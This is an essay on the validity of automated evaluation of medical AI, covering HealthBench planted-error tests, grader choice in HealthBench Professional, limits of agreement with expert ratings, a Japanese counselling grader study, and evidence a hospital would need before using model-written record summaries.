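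Ties were the most common result on all three benchmarks. Farrow and colleagues measured discrimination as the share of pairs in which the original reply scored higher, plus half the share of ties, so 0.5 means chance and 1 means the original always won. HealthBench discriminated best, at 0.599, which means the original won only about 20 more pairs per hundred than it lost (2 × 0.599 − 1 = 0.198). HealthBench Professional, its 2026 successor, was close to chance.

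The criteria seem to be mostly at fault. When Farrow and colleagues replaced the grader with two other models, ties were still the most common result. Rubrics worked better when they named the altered fact, but a physician who writes criteria in advance can't list every wrong dose a model might invent. Wrong doses and wrong treatment thresholds were among the errors rubrics detected least often, although the clinical reviewers agreed they were serious. HealthBench Professional averages about two criteria per case, compared with 11 in the questions sampled from HealthBench, so its criteria are even less likely to cover the altered fact. This gap in the criteria is construct under-representation, and training the grader to agree better with physicians on the existing criteria would not fix it.

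Nobody had verified that the original replies were free of errors, which weakens the comparison because some may have deserved to lose points. But such errors wouldn't explain why adding another serious mistake so often left the score unchanged.

Farrow and colleagues also tested a system that checks each statement against web searches, using 380 pairs with tied scores. The system selected the planted error for checking in 88.7 per cent of pairs and flagged it as unsupported in 87.5 per cent of those, or about 78 per cent of all pairs. It also flagged statements in 55.3 per cent of the original replies. A hospital could use such a system to choose what a pharmacist should review, but not to replace the pharmacist.

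### The 2026 successor and its set-up

HealthBench Professional samples more realistic tasks than the original HealthBench. Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026) describe in *MDIA* how OpenAI selected its 525 cases from 15,079 conversations between clinicians and a chatbot. Answers written by physicians scored 0.437 out of 1, GPT-5.4 scored 0.481, and OpenAI's ChatGPT for Clinicians scored 0.590. A reader could easily conclude from these scores that the models give better answers than doctors.

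Employees of TietAI wrote the paper and tested the company's own medical system on the benchmark. Their results suggest caution about small differences in score. In 115 of the cases, the clinician asks a follow-up question, but the standard evaluation code passes on only the last message. A system might receive "now give me a table" without the earlier messages describing what the table should contain. When the whole conversation was passed on, the unchanged system's score rose from 0.610 to 0.660 with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the grader and from 0.522 to 0.585 with GPT-5. Since the gain with Gemini came entirely from those 115 cases, their average must have risen by about 23 points out of 100.

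The choice of grader mattered even more. With the full conversation, the Gemini grader's score was 7.5 points higher than the GPT-5 grader's, while the published gap between GPT-5.4 and the physicians is only 4.4 points. TietAI's system runs on Gemini models, so the Gemini grader may have given higher scores to a familiar style, but the comparison can't establish that. Length may also add irrelevant variance. *InclusionMed* (2026) uses a length-adjusted HealthBench Professional score because longer replies can influence automated grading.

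### Why agreement with experts is not enough

Researchers usually validate a model grader by comparing its scores with human ratings, as Croxford and colleagues did for the PDSQI-9. Chehbouni and colleagues point out that this is convergent evidence, which has force only if the human ratings are themselves valid. A small calculation shows how much can go wrong. Suppose expert ratings E of a set of summaries combine their true quality Q with an unrelated feature S, polished style:

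E = 0.6Q + 0.8S

If Q and S each have a variance of 1, the ratings correlate 0.6 with quality and 0.8 with style. A grader that responds only to style will then correlate 0.8 with the experts and zero with quality. Another grader, with scores of 0.96Q + 0.28S, also correlates 0.8 with the experts (0.96 × 0.6 + 0.28 × 0.8), but it correlates 0.96 with quality. Agreement with the experts therefore cannot distinguish a useless grader from one that is better than the experts. Planted errors could, because only the style-only grader would give full marks to a polished summary with a wrong dose.

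The grader may also be measuring a different quality from the one the humans rated. Chehbouni and colleagues give the example of SummEval, a set of summaries with human ratings that many researchers use to test graders. The original raters saw five summaries at a time and scored fluency from 1 to 5, based on the quality of individual sentences. Of three later papers, one used its own definition and a scale from 1 to 3, another kept the original definition but also tried a scale from 1 to 100, and a third gave the grader no definition. A high correlation between the grader's scores and the human ratings in any of these papers is hard to interpret, because the grader and the raters had different instructions.

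Errors can also accumulate between the task and the score. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) examines this for agents, AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps, such as changing a customer's flight booking. An agent benchmark may use one model to generate the tasks, a second to play the customer, and a third to grade the result. Caban proposes multiplying the validity of the three stages. If they retain 70, 80 and 75 per cent of the valid signal, the final score retains at most 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 42 per cent.

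There is good evidence that the individual stages go wrong. Caban cites a study that found flawed tasks in seven of ten popular agent benchmarks, including airline tasks, 38 per cent of which an agent passed by doing nothing. In another study, agents' success rates varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Of the 55 papers Caban surveyed, 26 reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement between raters. Caban chose the papers to illustrate particular problems, so this is not an estimate for the whole field.

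The multiplication is less secure, and Caban calls it a heuristic. In the example with style, it would give a grader's correlation with quality as 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. That is correct if the grader differs from the experts only by random noise, but the two graders above had correlations of 0 and 0.96. Multiplying is useful for guarding against judging a long chain by its best link, but the product should not be reported as an estimate of validity.

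### Consistent graders and a counselling panel

Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment*, compared four model graders with 15 counselling experts on 18 complete counselling sessions in Japanese. AI models played both counsellor and client. Each model grader scored every session three times, rating four counselling skills and overall quality from 1 to 5. Eight to ten of the experts scored each session.

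The graders' consistency across runs ranged from an intraclass correlation of 0.33 to 0.96, depending on the grader and the quality. Even when the graders were consistent, their scores were not close to the panel's. All four rated overall quality higher than the panel did, by 1.17 to 1.93 points on average. The table shows the overall quality scores for two sets of six sessions in which GPT-4-turbo played the counsellor, with minimal instructions in one set and a structured procedure in the other. The last column gives each grader's average distance from the panel over all 18 sessions and all five qualities.

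| | Overall score, minimal instructions | Overall score, structured procedure | Distance from panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | 2.39 | 3.22 | |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.03 | 3.97 | 0.60 |
| Fable 5 | 4.44 | 3.97 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.61 | 4.14 | 1.04 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4.72 | 4.92 | 1.21 |

The experts clearly preferred the structured sessions. Only Gemini, whose scores were furthest from the panel's, ranked the two sets as the experts did. The other three graders scored the structured sessions slightly or clearly lower. Subtracting a constant from each grader's scores would bring them closer to the experts' level but would not correct the order. Someone who used GPT-5.5's overall scores to choose between the two sets of instructions would have picked the set the experts liked less.

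The written comments suggest why the experts and graders disagreed. Experts criticised shallow responses to clients' emotions, while the graders often rewarded a respectful tone, an orderly structure and quick progress towards a plan. But individual experts' ratings were not very reliable either. The intraclass correlation for a single expert was between 0.20 and 0.26 for four of the five qualities and only 0.03 for "softening sustain talk" (responding well to a client's reasons for not changing). The simulated clients hardly resisted change, so there was little of this skill to observe. Averaging the experts' ratings gave an estimated reliability of 0.79 to 0.84 for the other four qualities, but only 0.30 for this one. The graders' high scores for this skill are therefore weak evidence against them, whereas their disagreement with the experts about overall quality should be taken seriously.

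### Are the summaries safe to use?

To claim that a model's record summaries are safe to use, the hospital would first have to define "safe", for example as patients coming to no more harm when doctors work from the summaries than from the full record. A benchmark, an expert instrument and a field trial would each support a different part of that claim.

| Evidence | What the hospital does | What it adds | What it leaves open |
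|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Has the model summarise 500 records and checks each summary for facts fixed in advance, such as allergies and current doses | How often the model loses or changes known facts, including in rare kinds of record, with a test that is cheap to repeat for every new version | Invented statements, misleading emphasis and anything else missing from the key |
| Expert instrument | Has doctors score a sample of summaries against the full records, with a pharmacist's error count as a check | Problems that nobody listed in advance, and a judgement of how serious they are | Whether a busy doctor would notice the same problems, and what she would do about them |
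| Field trial | Randomly assigns doctors or wards to work with or without the summaries | Effects on prescriptions, delays, workload and harm to patients | Why harm occurred, and whether the result holds at other hospitals or for the next model |

Only the trial measures harm to patients, and Cruz and Rey-Blanco warn that benchmark results cannot replace trials led by clinicians. But serious harm is rare, so the trial would have to be large. If serious harm affects one patient in 1,000 without the summaries, a trial would need about 23,500 patients in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling, and more if it assigned whole wards rather than individual patients. A smaller trial could count events that can lead to harm, such as prescriptions that conflict with a recorded allergy.

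It makes sense to run the benchmark first, because a hospital can reject a model that omits one allergy in 20 without convening a panel of doctors. The doctors' scores can then show whether a trial would be acceptable and which errors its organisers should watch for. If doctors in the trial stop opening the full record once they have a summary, a low error rate from the earlier tests is less reassuring, because nobody is checking for the remaining errors. If the supplier replaces the model after the trial, the hospital should rerun the benchmark and have doctors score new summaries before assuming that the trial's result still applies.
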